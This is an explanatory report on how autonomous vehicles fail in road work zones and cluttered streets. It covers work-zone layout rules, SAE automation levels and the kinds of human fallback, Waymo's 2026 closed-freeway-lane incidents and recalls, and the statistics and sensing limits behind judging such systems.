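# Autonomous vehicles in construction zones and cluttered streets: how they fail, and the case for human fallback

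## Work zones, automated driving and the kinds of human fallback

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself, on some roads and in some conditions, without a person steering or braking. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. A work zone is a stretch of road where construction, maintenance or utility work changes the normal layout or closes lanes. The crew uses cones, signs, paint and hand signals to set up a temporary layout, which overrides the permanent one while the work lasts.

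Work zones are dangerous even for human drivers. *WZPlanner* (2026), a paper on planning a path through road works, cites federal figures of about one work-zone death for every 4 billion miles that vehicles travel in the United States. ADS developers rely on the fairly stable lanes, traffic control and maps of ordinary roads. In a work zone, lanes narrow or shift, shoulders become travel lanes, ramps move, detours appear that no map shows, and workers and machines occupy unusual positions. *WZPlanner* treats safe driving under these conditions as an open problem, and *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (2025) points to several recent autonomous vehicle accidents in work zones.

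People often propose keeping a person ready to step in. This is hard to judge in general because "human fallback" can mean a driver with hands near the wheel, an employee in a distant control room or a crew in a recovery van. These people see different things and need different amounts of time to respond.

### How a crew lays out a work zone

The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the national rules for American road signs, signals and markings in the current edition of its *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (2025), known as the MUTCD. The latest revision made only minor technical corrections, according to the Federal Register (2026). Part 6, *Temporary Traffic Control* (2023), covers road works. It defines a work zone as running from the first warning sign, or the first flashing light on a work vehicle, to the END ROAD WORK sign or the last traffic control device, and divides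 it into four areas.

In the advance warning area, signs warn drivers of what is coming. On a freeway, FHWA recommends spacing a series of three signs so that the farthest is about a mile before the lane closes. On a slow residential street, a single sign 100 feet ahead may be enough.

In the transition area, traffic leaves its normal path. The usual means is a taper, a slanting row of channelizing devices that narrows a lane down to nothing. Channelizing devices are the cones, drums, posts and barricades that mark where traffic may and may not go. The length of a taper that merges one lane into another depends on the speed S, in miles per hour, and on the distance W, in feet, that traffic must move sideways. FHWA's minimum length L, in feet, is:

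- L = W × S at 45 mph or more
- L = W × S² / 60 at 40 mph or less

A 12-foot lane therefore needs a taper of 780 feet at 65 mph, but only 180 feet at 30 mph.

The activity area, where the work happens, contains a work space closed to traffic, a traffic space for passing vehicles, and often a buffer space, an empty strip that gives a stray vehicle room to recover. Drivers return to their normal path in the termination area, sometimes along a taper of 50 to 100 feet. A fixed row of cones does not suit work that moves along the road, such as line painting, so crews may instead use arrow boards and flashing lights on trucks. Flaggers are workers who stop and release traffic with a STOP/SLOW paddle.

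Most of these devices would not stop a car. FHWA requires that cones not damage a vehicle that hits them and that drums be made of light, deformable material. Temporary barriers shield some work spaces, but many closures consist only of cones and signs. If a driver or automated driving software misreads such a closure, there may be nothing solid to stop the vehicle before it reaches the workers.

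The public body that controls the road is responsible for the layout. People trained in traffic control should draw up a plan before the crew occupies the site, and a contractor may propose a different plan for the road agency to approve. FHWA also wants a trained person to check, by day and by night, that the devices match the plan and still work as the job progresses. After a crash, officials set up a similar zone quickly, and FHWA concedes that specific plans for such incidents are hard to make.

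Work zone layouts vary a great deal from site to site, as FHWA intends. The manual offers typical layouts, which engineers should alter to fit the place. Human drivers handle this variation better than software does. Caltrans' *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026), the California transportation department's edition of a federal chapter, says current driving automation has a "lack of tolerance" for non-uniform devices. It lists temporary devices and flaggers among the things these systems have limited ability to interpret. A companion chapter, Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), suggests that road agencies space signs consistently, mark the end of each zone and remove old lane lines promptly, since leftover lines can put an automated vehicle in the wrong position. Agencies are not required to follow these suggestions.

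### One moment of driving, step by step

Suppose an autonomous car approaches a taper at dusk. It first senses the scene with cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Detection software then turns the raw signals into objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. For example, some orange pixels and a few laser returns become a cone 60 metres ahead, at the left edge of the lane. Next, the ADS predicts where the truck alongside and the worker behind the cones will be over the next few seconds.

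Many systems also compare the sensor data with a detailed map, made in advance, of where lanes, signs and signals normally are. The map shows what the sensors cannot detect, such as the course of the lane beyond a crest, but it may still show a lane as open when a crew closed it that morning. The planner, a part of the ADS, uses the objects, the predictions and the map to choose the vehicle's path and speed. Control software then converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

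The software can miss a closure at any of these steps. Detection may miss a cone that has fallen over. It may also find every cone while the planner treats them as separate small obstacles with drivable gaps between them, because no part of the software has recognized that the row closes the lane.

Newer "end-to-end" systems merge most of these steps. Developers train one large neural network on recorded driving to turn sensor data into a path, with no fixed hand-off from detection to prediction to planning. *WZPlanner* is one such system. Its training data include synthetic scenes that mark the work zone's boundary and the lanes as well as the correct path, which suggests that a merged system can still keep what the separate steps produced.

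Other researchers use vision-language models (VLMs), networks trained on both images and text, hoping that their general knowledge will carry over to unfamiliar scenes. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning*, which describes itself as the first evaluation of such planners in work zones, found that current models struggle significantly there. It proposes REACT-Drive, which improved the planned paths by matching bad outputs to a library of known failures and patching them. *WorkDrive* (2026) objects that patching the output leaves the model's own reasoning as weak as before. It argues that existing datasets record the path a vehicle should take but not the reason for it, so it adds written chains of cause and effect to work-zone scenes and trains a model on them. The disagreement matters for investigating failures, because an engineer can check whether detection found the cones in a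 system with separate steps, but that check may be much harder in a system that merges them.

### Who must respond when the system fails

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard J3016, provides the common vocabulary for automated driving and sorts systems into six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for work zones, and they differ in who must respond when the system fails.

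At Level 2, the driver is the fallback at all times and must act without being prompted. The system steers and controls speed, but the person does everything else, including watching the road. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. This division of labour already causes trouble in work zones. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reviews earlier research in which drivers with adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance were more likely to exceed posted limits, particularly when the system held an earlier set speed after the road had changed.

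At Level 3 the ADS performs the whole driving task, and the person in the driver's seat may stop watching but must respond to a request to intervene. *Levels of Automation*, from the industry association Alliance for Automotive Innovation, gives the example of a system for slow, dense freeway traffic that alerts the driver when the traffic clears or the freeway is about to end. The driver must also react to vehicle failures that affect the driving and decide whether and how to bring the vehicle to a safe stop, according to a copy of SAE's role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*.

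At Level 4, the ADS must handle the failure itself, even if no person responds. It still works only within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developer designed it. When it cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits autonomous vehicle testing in the state. The January 2026 draft of its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The draft definition does not specify where the vehicle should stop. If a car stops in the only open lane beside a closure, whether it has reduced the risk depends on the traffic behind it.

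The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is slightly less clear than this suggests. Under the 2021 revision of the standard, a Level 3 system may perform some of the fallback itself and a Level 4 system may send some alerts to people on board, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*. The two levels still differ in whether safety depends on someone responding.

A developer can exclude work zones from the ODD. This protects people only if the ADS recognises a work zone when it reaches one, because a crew can set one up overnight on a street where the system normally drives. The Level 3 request and the Level 4 stop also depend on the ADS detecting that something is wrong. In a silent failure, the ADS does not detect its error, so the vehicle neither stops nor requests help.

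### Five kinds of human fallback

In everyday use, human fallback means any arrangement in which a person drives or advises when the ADS cannot handle a situation. The term covers at least five quite different arrangements.

In a takeover, control passes to the person in the driving seat, who is usually an ordinary motorist. At Level 2, that person should already have been watching the road. At Level 3, they may have been reading and first have to work out what is happening.

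A test driver sits in the same seat but works for the manufacturer. In its draft, the California DMV expects this driver to monitor the road and the ADS throughout and to be ready to take over immediately, even if the system is a Level 4 design. Under the rules California adopted in April 2026, summarised in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), manufacturers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they apply to deploy commercially. For heavy vehicles, the figure is 500,000 miles at each stage.

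In remote assistance, an off-site person answers queries from the vehicle, gives it a new goal or suggests a path, while the ADS continues to do the driving. For instance, an assistant might confirm that the cones ahead close the right lane and that the car may cross a solid line to get round them.

In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates over a data link in real time. The draft requires that person to hold the right class of licence. Outsiders can easily confuse remote driving with remote assistance, since both may involve an employee at a desk with several screens. But a delay or break in the link has very different consequences when the employee is steering.

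Finally, a company can send staff to retrieve a car that has stopped and cannot leave. They may drive it away manually or have it towed. This help arrives after the emergency and mainly serves to clear the road.

SAE does not count remote assistance at Level 4 as fallback. California DMV's draft, which builds on the SAE standard, defines fallback as the response to a system failure or an exit from the ODD. Either a user takes over the driving or brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, or the ADS reaches that condition itself. A remote assistant does not drive. According to the draft, the assistant helps a trip continue when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant may also prompt the ADS to stop, but the ADS must carry out the stop. A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach safety even if the assistant is busy, mistaken or cut off. The draft does let a remote driver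 perform the fallback as well as drive.

A company that mentions its remote staff when asked what happens in a failure may therefore be describing how its cars get moving again. The ADS itself has to stop the car safely, and the company has to demonstrate separately that it does.

### What makes a street cluttered

Automated driving also fails in some cluttered environments where there is no formal closure. A cluttered environment has many obstacles, areas hidden from view and little room to pass. An example is a narrow street with delivery vans on both sides, bins on the roadway and people stepping out between the vans.

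Each property makes a different step of the driving task harder. When there are many obstacles, the system has to detect more objects and predict their movement, even though some partly hide others. When parts of the scene are hidden, the planner has to allow for a person or vehicle that no sensor has yet detected. When there is little room to pass, a small error in position can cause a collision, and a cautious system may find no acceptable path and stop.

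In an urban work zone, an automated vehicle often has to deal with clutter as well as interpret the closure. FHWA notes that building sites that spread over the sidewalk force pedestrians off the curb and into conflict with moving vehicles, and it warns against fences that restrict what road users can see. A closed lane on an open freeway usually has long sight lines and few objects, so the hard part is understanding what the cones mean.

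### One lane closure, and who could help

On a freeway with a 65 mph limit, a car travelling at the limit covers about 95 feet each second. If a crew closes the 12-foot-wide right lane, FHWA's recommended sign spacings, taper formula and suggested buffer length for that speed give the following distances and times.

| Stretch of road | Length | Time at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| First warning sign to start of taper | 5,140 feet | 54 seconds |
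| Taper | 780 feet | 8 seconds |
| Buffer space before the work | 645 feet | 7 seconds |

If the ADS of an autonomous car in the right lane reads the first sign correctly, the car has most of a minute to change lanes without human help. If it finds no gap in the traffic to its left, a Level 3 system can request a takeover, and a Level 4 system can slow down and send a question to a remote assistant. Either kind of help has to start early, because only about 10 seconds remain between the last sign and the taper. In that time, a Level 3 driver would have to look up, make sense of the cones and steer, or a remote assistant would have to receive the images, judge them and reply.

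Once the car is among the cones, only someone who is already watching can help. A Level 2 driver or a test driver who brakes at the first cone can stop in roughly 645 feet, before the taper ends. A remote driver who is already in control could do much the same, but the delay in the link would lengthen the stopping distance. A Level 4 ADS that detects its mistake at this point must stop by itself.

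Once the car has stopped, people have time to decide what to do, although traffic may still be passing at full speed a few feet away. A remote assistant can suggest a way back into the open lane, or a remote driver can steer the car out. If neither works, the company can send staff to fetch it.

If the ADS instead mistakes the closed lane for an open one, it sends no request, so the Level 3 driver gets no alert, the remote assistant gets no question, and retrieval staff have no stopped vehicle to retrieve. The vehicle travels from the first cone to the work space in about 15 seconds. In that time, only a person already watching the road can help, which in practice means a Level 2 driver or a test driver.

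## Driverless cars in closed freeway lanes: the Waymo record and what it shows

Driverless taxis have made much the same mistake on real freeways. Between April and November 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. Most public information about these entries comes from Waymo's own recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency responsible for vehicle defects. Because Waymo owns all the cars, a recall here means a formal defect report and usually a software update, rather than a visit to a dealer.

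Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The first entries in the filings came about five months later.

### Thirteen entries in the spring

The first six entries into freeway construction zones happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo wrote in its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), that its cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. The road agency had planned the works, so in principle Waymo could have known about them before any car arrived. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced operational measures to improve its awareness of closures and response to them.

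On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, this time driving between the cones that marked the adjacent lane as closed. Waymo said the ADS had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, because in the first case the software may have detected the cones and steered through them anyway. Waymo did not say which reason applied to which cars, and it left the form's separate box for the cause empty.

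The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again because of "these and other events". That wording suggests that the thirteen entries in the filing may not cover every event.

Waymo said publicly that it had paused freeway trips over how well its cars handled construction zones, and was building "recent technical learnings" into its software. SFist (2026) noted that the company named no incident, and that several news outlets pointed to a video from a Bay Area rider whose car had behaved strangely in a construction zone.

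Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS that he and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to their home in San Francisco when the lanes ahead began to merge and their Waymo became erratic. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he recalls construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up. Police chased it, and it eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. Waymo later gave him three free rides worth up to $40 each.

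This is one frightened passenger's memory, and CBS does not match the ride to a particular entry in the filing. Slade's account does fit Waymo's own description of cars that drive "at speed" in construction zones. He noticed the signs and lights, which suggests that an untrained person could understand the scene. But a robotaxi passenger has no part in the driving and is not a fallback in any of the five senses described earlier.

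### The June remedy

Waymo's Safety Board, a second internal body, asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall the cars. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 cars, all of which used the fifth generation of Waymo's ADS and could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect.

The agency acknowledged the recall on 17 June in NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter that described the remedy as still under development. The version of the filing that NHTSA received that day had only a general sentence about software improvements and "additional operational protocols". Waymo amended it on 2 July and set out what it had changed:

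- better recognition of freeway construction zones
- a more appropriate priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards
- a lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone
- a better response to authorised emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone
- operational changes to identify pre-planned construction zones and reduce the chance of entering them
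- operational changes that allow more remote assistance if a car does enter a freeway construction zone

Only the two changes to recognition and priority, along with the work on pre-planned zones, aim to keep a car out of a construction zone. The rest limit the harm once a car is in or near one. The lower speed and the better response to emergency vehicles work only if the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, so neither would help in a silent failure. The extra remote assistance might have the same weakness, since Waymo did not explain how an assistant would learn that a car had entered a zone.

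Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and had reached every affected car by 29 June. It began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Public rides took longer to return. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, the company let its cars back onto highways in July, starting with Phoenix.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes after the remedy. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's next recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In the first eight, the cars failed to identify lanes that crews or police had closed with cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền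 Phong.

On 6 November, Waymo limited where its cars could operate, to keep them away from closed freeway lanes. On 9 November, three cars drove into a work area marked off by cones. Waymo added further restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

Press reports disagree about the date of the best-known of these incidents, in which three cars entered an active closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, puts it in the previous week, which began on 9 November. The later date is more likely because it matches the three entries in the recall documents. If the earlier date is right, the Burlingame cars were among the first eight, and Waymo's new limits may have been a response to them. Either way, three cars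 entered closed lanes after the limits took effect.

### California's freeway ban and the second recall

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It announced the decision on 17 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the order restricts both of Waymo's permits to run cars with nobody at the wheel, one for commercial deployment and one for driverless testing. It does not affect surface streets.

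The department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. It also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department as stressing that the November entries came "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". The ban will last until Waymo gives the department sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

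Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, it had previously offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086 over closed freeway lanes and a separate recall over police hand signals at intersections. Each covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, and includes both the fifth and sixth generations of the automated driving system, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo said the closed-lane defect arises in "unusual circumstances" and that it was still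 working on a remedy. Rivers reported that the only measure in place at the end of November was keeping the cars off freeways.

Excluding freeways is a crude measure, but unlike excluding work zones from the ODD, it does not depend on the car recognising a work zone. A freeway is much easier to exclude because it is always on the map. Avoiding freeways makes trips longer or slower, and Engadget points out that it could also make the service more expensive. The measure does not address work zones on city streets, where the cars still run.

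Waymo also told CBS News that it would continue to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which Engadget understood to mean outside California. On freeways, then, the company has gone back to a fallback in which a person is already watching the road and could at least notice a silent failure.

### What the count leaves out

Waymo has not published how many closures its cars met, so the count of 24 entries does not give a failure rate. If the cars met 1,000 closures during the autumn weeks in which they entered eleven, they entered about 1 in 90, which would clearly be intolerable. If they met 100,000, they entered about 1 in 9,000, which might be tolerable.

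The same gap makes it hard to judge the June remedy. Waymo's filing lists thirteen entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the later recall lists eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The two periods are not comparable, so the similar counts do not establish that the remedy made no difference. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, so its cars may have met many more closures in the autumn. The entries also determined the start or end date of each period, which makes any rate calculated from them look higher than the long-run average. The reported counts give little information about July, August and September.

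It is safer to conclude that each corrective measure was incomplete, because cars entered closed lanes after the April restrictions, the June software and the November route limits. The evidence on the April restrictions is weak, since Waymo did not state whether they applied in the Bay Area, and the seven cars there drove between cones rather than past a ramp sign. The evidence on the later measures is stronger. Every affected car had received the June software more than three months before the October entries, and the November limits failed within three days.

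Waymo's school bus recall followed a similar course. The company recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after robotaxis passed stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. NHTSA reopened the question in November 2026, and most of the violations it is examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to The Straits Times. An update can reach every car in a fleet without correcting the behaviour in every situation, and people outside the company generally find out when it recurs.

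The filings also omit most of the information needed to judge human fallback. Waymo lists more remote assistance among the June changes, but the accounts of the October and November entries omit whether a remote assistant saw any of the cars, how soon, and what the assistant did. Assistants may have shortened some of these incidents, but they may equally have approved a wrong path or never received a question. Waymo could help settle this by publishing, for each entry, when the car first requested help and when it left the closed lane or stopped.

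All of these counts come from Waymo, and NHTSA acknowledged the company's report in its letter of 17 June without verifying it. Federal law requires such reports, and Waymo has reason to fear the consequences of hiding an entry that police or road crews saw. An entry with no witnesses is easier to miss, especially if the software did not record it as an error.

### One error in many cars

Fifteen of the 24 entries fell on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Human drivers differ in eyesight, habits and attention, so one driver's mistake does not usually mean that the next six will make it too, although drivers do sometimes follow one another into a badly marked closure.

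Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so if one car misreads an arrangement of cones, each car that follows is likely to misread it too until the crew moves the cones or the company intervenes. The workers behind the cones then face a series of cars, and the danger to them depends on how quickly someone at the company notices the first car entering the closed lane and diverts the rest of the fleet.

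Shared software is probably only part of the explanation. In its filing, Waymo gives the number of cars and the date, but not whether the five Phoenix cars, or the seven in the Bay Area, all entered the same closure. A poorly laid out site could also have contributed, although Waymo attributes the entries to its own system and does not blame the road crews.

The same property helps with repairs. Waymo updated 3,871 cars in two weeks, and in principle a car that encounters a closure can alert all the others within minutes. No safety campaign could change the habits of thousands of human drivers so fast. Whether a fleet does better or worse than human drivers here depends on whether someone notices the first error. The five entries in Phoenix on 19 April came eight days after the first one there, and Waymo's committee began its review only on 20 April.

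Clustering also reduces how much evidence the entries provide. Seven cars that make one mistake at one site provide a little more evidence than one car would, but much less than seven cars at seven sites. Critics should therefore not treat the 24 entries as 24 separate discoveries about the software. The same reasoning applies to successes. A hundred cars correctly passing one well-marked closure in an evening would not give Waymo a hundred separate successes to count.

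### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries overall than human drivers. Potter's news report repeats these figures but does not independently confirm them. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data itself and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). That analysis is independent of the company, but it compares Waymo with its own past, not with human drivers. The newspaper also reports that Waymo cars were in three times as many Los Angeles accidents last year as the year before, but the fleet was growing, and total accidents can rise while the rate per mile falls.

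Even if the company's figures are right, they provide little information about how its cars handle closed lanes. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anything isn't counted in the crash statistics. The eleven autumn entries, which Waymo says caused no collisions or injuries, would leave its crash rate unchanged or lower it slightly, because the cars covered some extra miles. Freeway rides are also recent and were available in fewer than half of Waymo's operating areas, so the overall average may mostly reflect other kinds of driving.

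A fleet can therefore be safer than human drivers on average and still be unacceptably dangerous to road workers. Passengers and other road users benefit from the lower average risk, while failures in closed lanes mainly endanger people on foot behind plastic cones. Waymo emphasised in its reply to the DMV that nobody was hurt. The DMV treated the entry itself as the hazard. Its view is more convincing for a repeated fault, because the cars had no control over whether workers were in the lane.

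Human drivers also enter closed lanes, which is why FHWA's layouts often include a buffer space. Waymo's rate of entry is unknown, so a count of human intrusions alone can't show whether its cars do this more often. That comparison would require the number of entries per closure passed, for Waymo and for human drivers, on similar roads at similar hours. It should also cover what happens after entry, because a driver who brakes at the first cone endangers fewer people than a car that, in the words of NHTSA's letter, may "continue driving at speed".

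Work-zone deaths are too rare to be a useful measure of a fleet's safety. A standard statistical rule shows how long a fleet would have to drive without a death to prove that its death rate is below the national average.

### How many closures a fleet would have to pass

Suppose that a car wrongly enters a closure with probability p each time it meets one, and that the encounters are independent. The chance of no entries in n encounters is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

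(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n encounters without a failure, and statisticians often call it the rule of three.

To show that its cars enter fewer than 1 in 10,000 closures, Waymo would need 3/n to be no more than 1/10,000. That takes about 30,000 encounters without a single entry. The threshold is only an example. The reported terms of California's ban ask for sufficient evidence and do not give a number. A stricter target needs proportionally more encounters, and so does a record with an entry or two in it:

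| Rate to rule out | No entries | One entry | Two entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |

Under the rule, a fleet would have to drive about 12 billion miles without a work-zone death to show that its rate is below the national figure of about one per 4 billion miles, which is too far to be a practical test. Entries into closed lanes are much more common than deaths, so a company or regulator can measure them within a useful time.

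Waymo reported no collisions among the eleven autumn entries, and its June filing mentions none among the thirteen in spring. If all 24 were free of collisions, then by the same rule the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as about 12%. The true figure may well be far lower, but 24 entries are too few to establish that.

Waymo has not published how many closures its cars encounter each day, so we can't tell how long it would take to collect 30,000 encounters. It would take 300 days at 100 a day, or 30 days at 1,000 a day. California could ask Waymo for this number. The rules the state adopted in 2026 include broader data reporting and enforcement tools, according to the California DMV.

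Waymo would need more encounters than this because its cars share software, so their encounters at the same closure are not independent. A correction used in surveys of grouped people, such as pupils in the same school, multiplies the number of encounters needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of times the fleet passes each closure and ρ measures how alike the outcomes at one closure are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. With ten passes per closure and ρ at 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and 30,000 encounters become 165,000. If the cars always behave identically at a given closure, all ten passes count as one, and Waymo would need 30,000 different closures. The closures would also have to resemble those the cars will meet later, since thousands of tidy daytime lane closures would be little evidence of how the cars would handle a ramp that a crew closes with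 one sign after dark.

A software update that changes how the ADS recognises cones or weighs hazards could introduce new errors, so encounters under the old version may not fully count as evidence for the new one. If Waymo updates this part of the system every few weeks, it may never reach 30,000 encounters with a single version, and it would have to argue that the versions are similar enough for their encounters to be combined.

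Waymo could gather these encounters with test drivers in the seat, which would protect road workers in the meantime. It would then have to count every time a driver stopped the car from entering a closure. Some of these would be judgement calls, because a driver who brakes early never finds out whether the car would have stopped by itself. Waymo could estimate this by replaying the recorded approach in simulation, but an outside reviewer would need the recordings to check the result.

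## Recognising a closure from cones, signs and people's signals

Waymo reported two possible faults to NHTSA in its first freeway recall, and one was a failure to recognise construction zones. To recognise a construction zone, the software has to detect the cones, signs and people in the scene and work out what they mean for the lane ahead.

Cones have no fixed meaning. A row along the shoulder leaves every lane open, but a row slanting across a lane closes it. Cones stacked on a truck, or left behind when the crew went home, mean nothing to passing traffic. *ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of road images from Carnegie Mellon University, chosen because they seemed to show roadwork or roadwork objects. Only about 80% showed active work zones. Software that treated every cone as a closure would sometimes brake hard for no reason, endangering the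 traffic behind it on a freeway.

### Gaps in a row of cones

In the 65 mph freeway closure described earlier, a 780-foot taper closes the 12-foot right lane. If, for example, the crew sets a cone every 65 feet, the taper has 13 cones, each one foot further into the lane than the one before. Beyond the taper, the crew might double the spacing to 130 feet and run the cones straight along the lane line.

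To pass between two cones without touching either, a car 16 feet long and 7 feet wide, including its mirrors, has to move sideways by about its own width while it is in the gap. At 65 mph, it has about 1.2 seconds to do this in the 130-foot gaps of the straight row, which is just possible in a brisk lane change. In the 65-foot gaps of the taper, it has half a second and would have to swerve violently. If it stayed in the middle of the lane, it would hit seven of the thirteen cones.

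A car that enters a coned-off lane at speed without hitting anything has therefore probably crossed from the open lane somewhere beyond the taper. The seven Bay Area cars that drove between cones in May fit this pattern.

By that point the signs and the slanting row may be half a mile behind the car. Only an empty lane and an occasional cone remain. The car takes more than a second to travel from one cone to the next, or 3 seconds in slow traffic at 30 mph. Nothing in the gap shows that the lane is closed, so the software has to keep treating it as closed from the taper onwards, until something indicates that it has reopened.

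### What the sensors pick up at 100 metres

A car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) needs about 105 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², plus the distance it covers before it starts braking. To stop before reaching a cone, the car's sensors would have to detect it from at least that far away.

A lidar whose beams are 0.1° apart horizontally and 0.2° apart vertically gets only two or three points from a traffic cone 100 metres away. At that distance, neighbouring beams are 17 centimetres apart across the road and 35 centimetres apart in height, so a cone 0.2 metres wide and 0.9 metres high catches about one column of beams and two or three rows. At 50 metres the cone would return about ten points, but the car covers those 50 metres in only 1.7 seconds.

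A camera does better. At 100 metres, the cone would be roughly 4 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall in a frame 1,920 pixels wide with a 50° field of view, about the same as ROADWork's. The camera also records colour, which helps distinguish a cone from a post or a bin.

The software has to detect more than one cone to recognise a closure, because the slant of the row closes the lane. In the example taper, neighbouring cones are 20 metres apart along the road and 0.3 metres apart across it. When the first cone is 100 metres away, the third is 140 metres away and 0.6 metres further into the lane. At that distance, the shift spans two or three columns of lidar beams. The software must either distinguish this row from a straight one from a handful of points or wait until more cones come into range.

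The taper gives the car another 780 feet after the first cone in which to merge or brake, so it doesn't necessarily have to stop at that cone. If the car reads the advance signs, it has most of a minute. Reading the signs early therefore helps far more than a better view of the cones, but signs are among the hardest things for current software to read.

### What training on work zones improves

General driving datasets contain few work zones. Ghosh and colleagues note that nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, has only 19 drives through work zones. They gathered 7,416 work-zone images from 18 American cities. They took about a third of the images with a phone in the Pittsburgh area and the rest from video a company had recorded for road inspection. They outlined 15 kinds of object, transcribed 360 different sign texts and wrote descriptions of the scenes. For many zones they also reconstructed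 the recording car's path, so researchers can compare a model's path with the human driver's.

They then compared existing models with versions that had learned from, or drew on, the new data.

| Task | Measure | Existing model | With ROADWork data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting work-zone objects | AP | 4.2 | 30.4 |
| Telling types of sign apart | AP | 1.1 | 25.0 |
| Reading words on small signs | Words correct | 13.2% | 34.5% |
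| Describing the scene | SPICE | 9.9 | 46.6 |

AP, or average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, outlines them more closely and raises fewer false alarms. SPICE compares the objects and relationships in a model's description with those in a human's. The existing detectors had learned from very large collections of images and text, but Ghosh and colleagues think these collections contained little about work zones.

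AP averages over common and rare objects and penalises loose outlines, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that the detector found 30% of the cones. The gap between near and distant objects is more informative, because a fast car most needs to recognise the distant ones. The same detector scored 44.5 on objects that looked large in the image and 13.3 on those that looked small. Pasting extra copies of rare signs into the training images raised the overall score for identifying sign types from 17.6 to 25.0, but the score for small signs slipped from 11.3 to 11.0. Even after the researchers cropped and enlarged the signs, the software misread about two words in three on the small ones.

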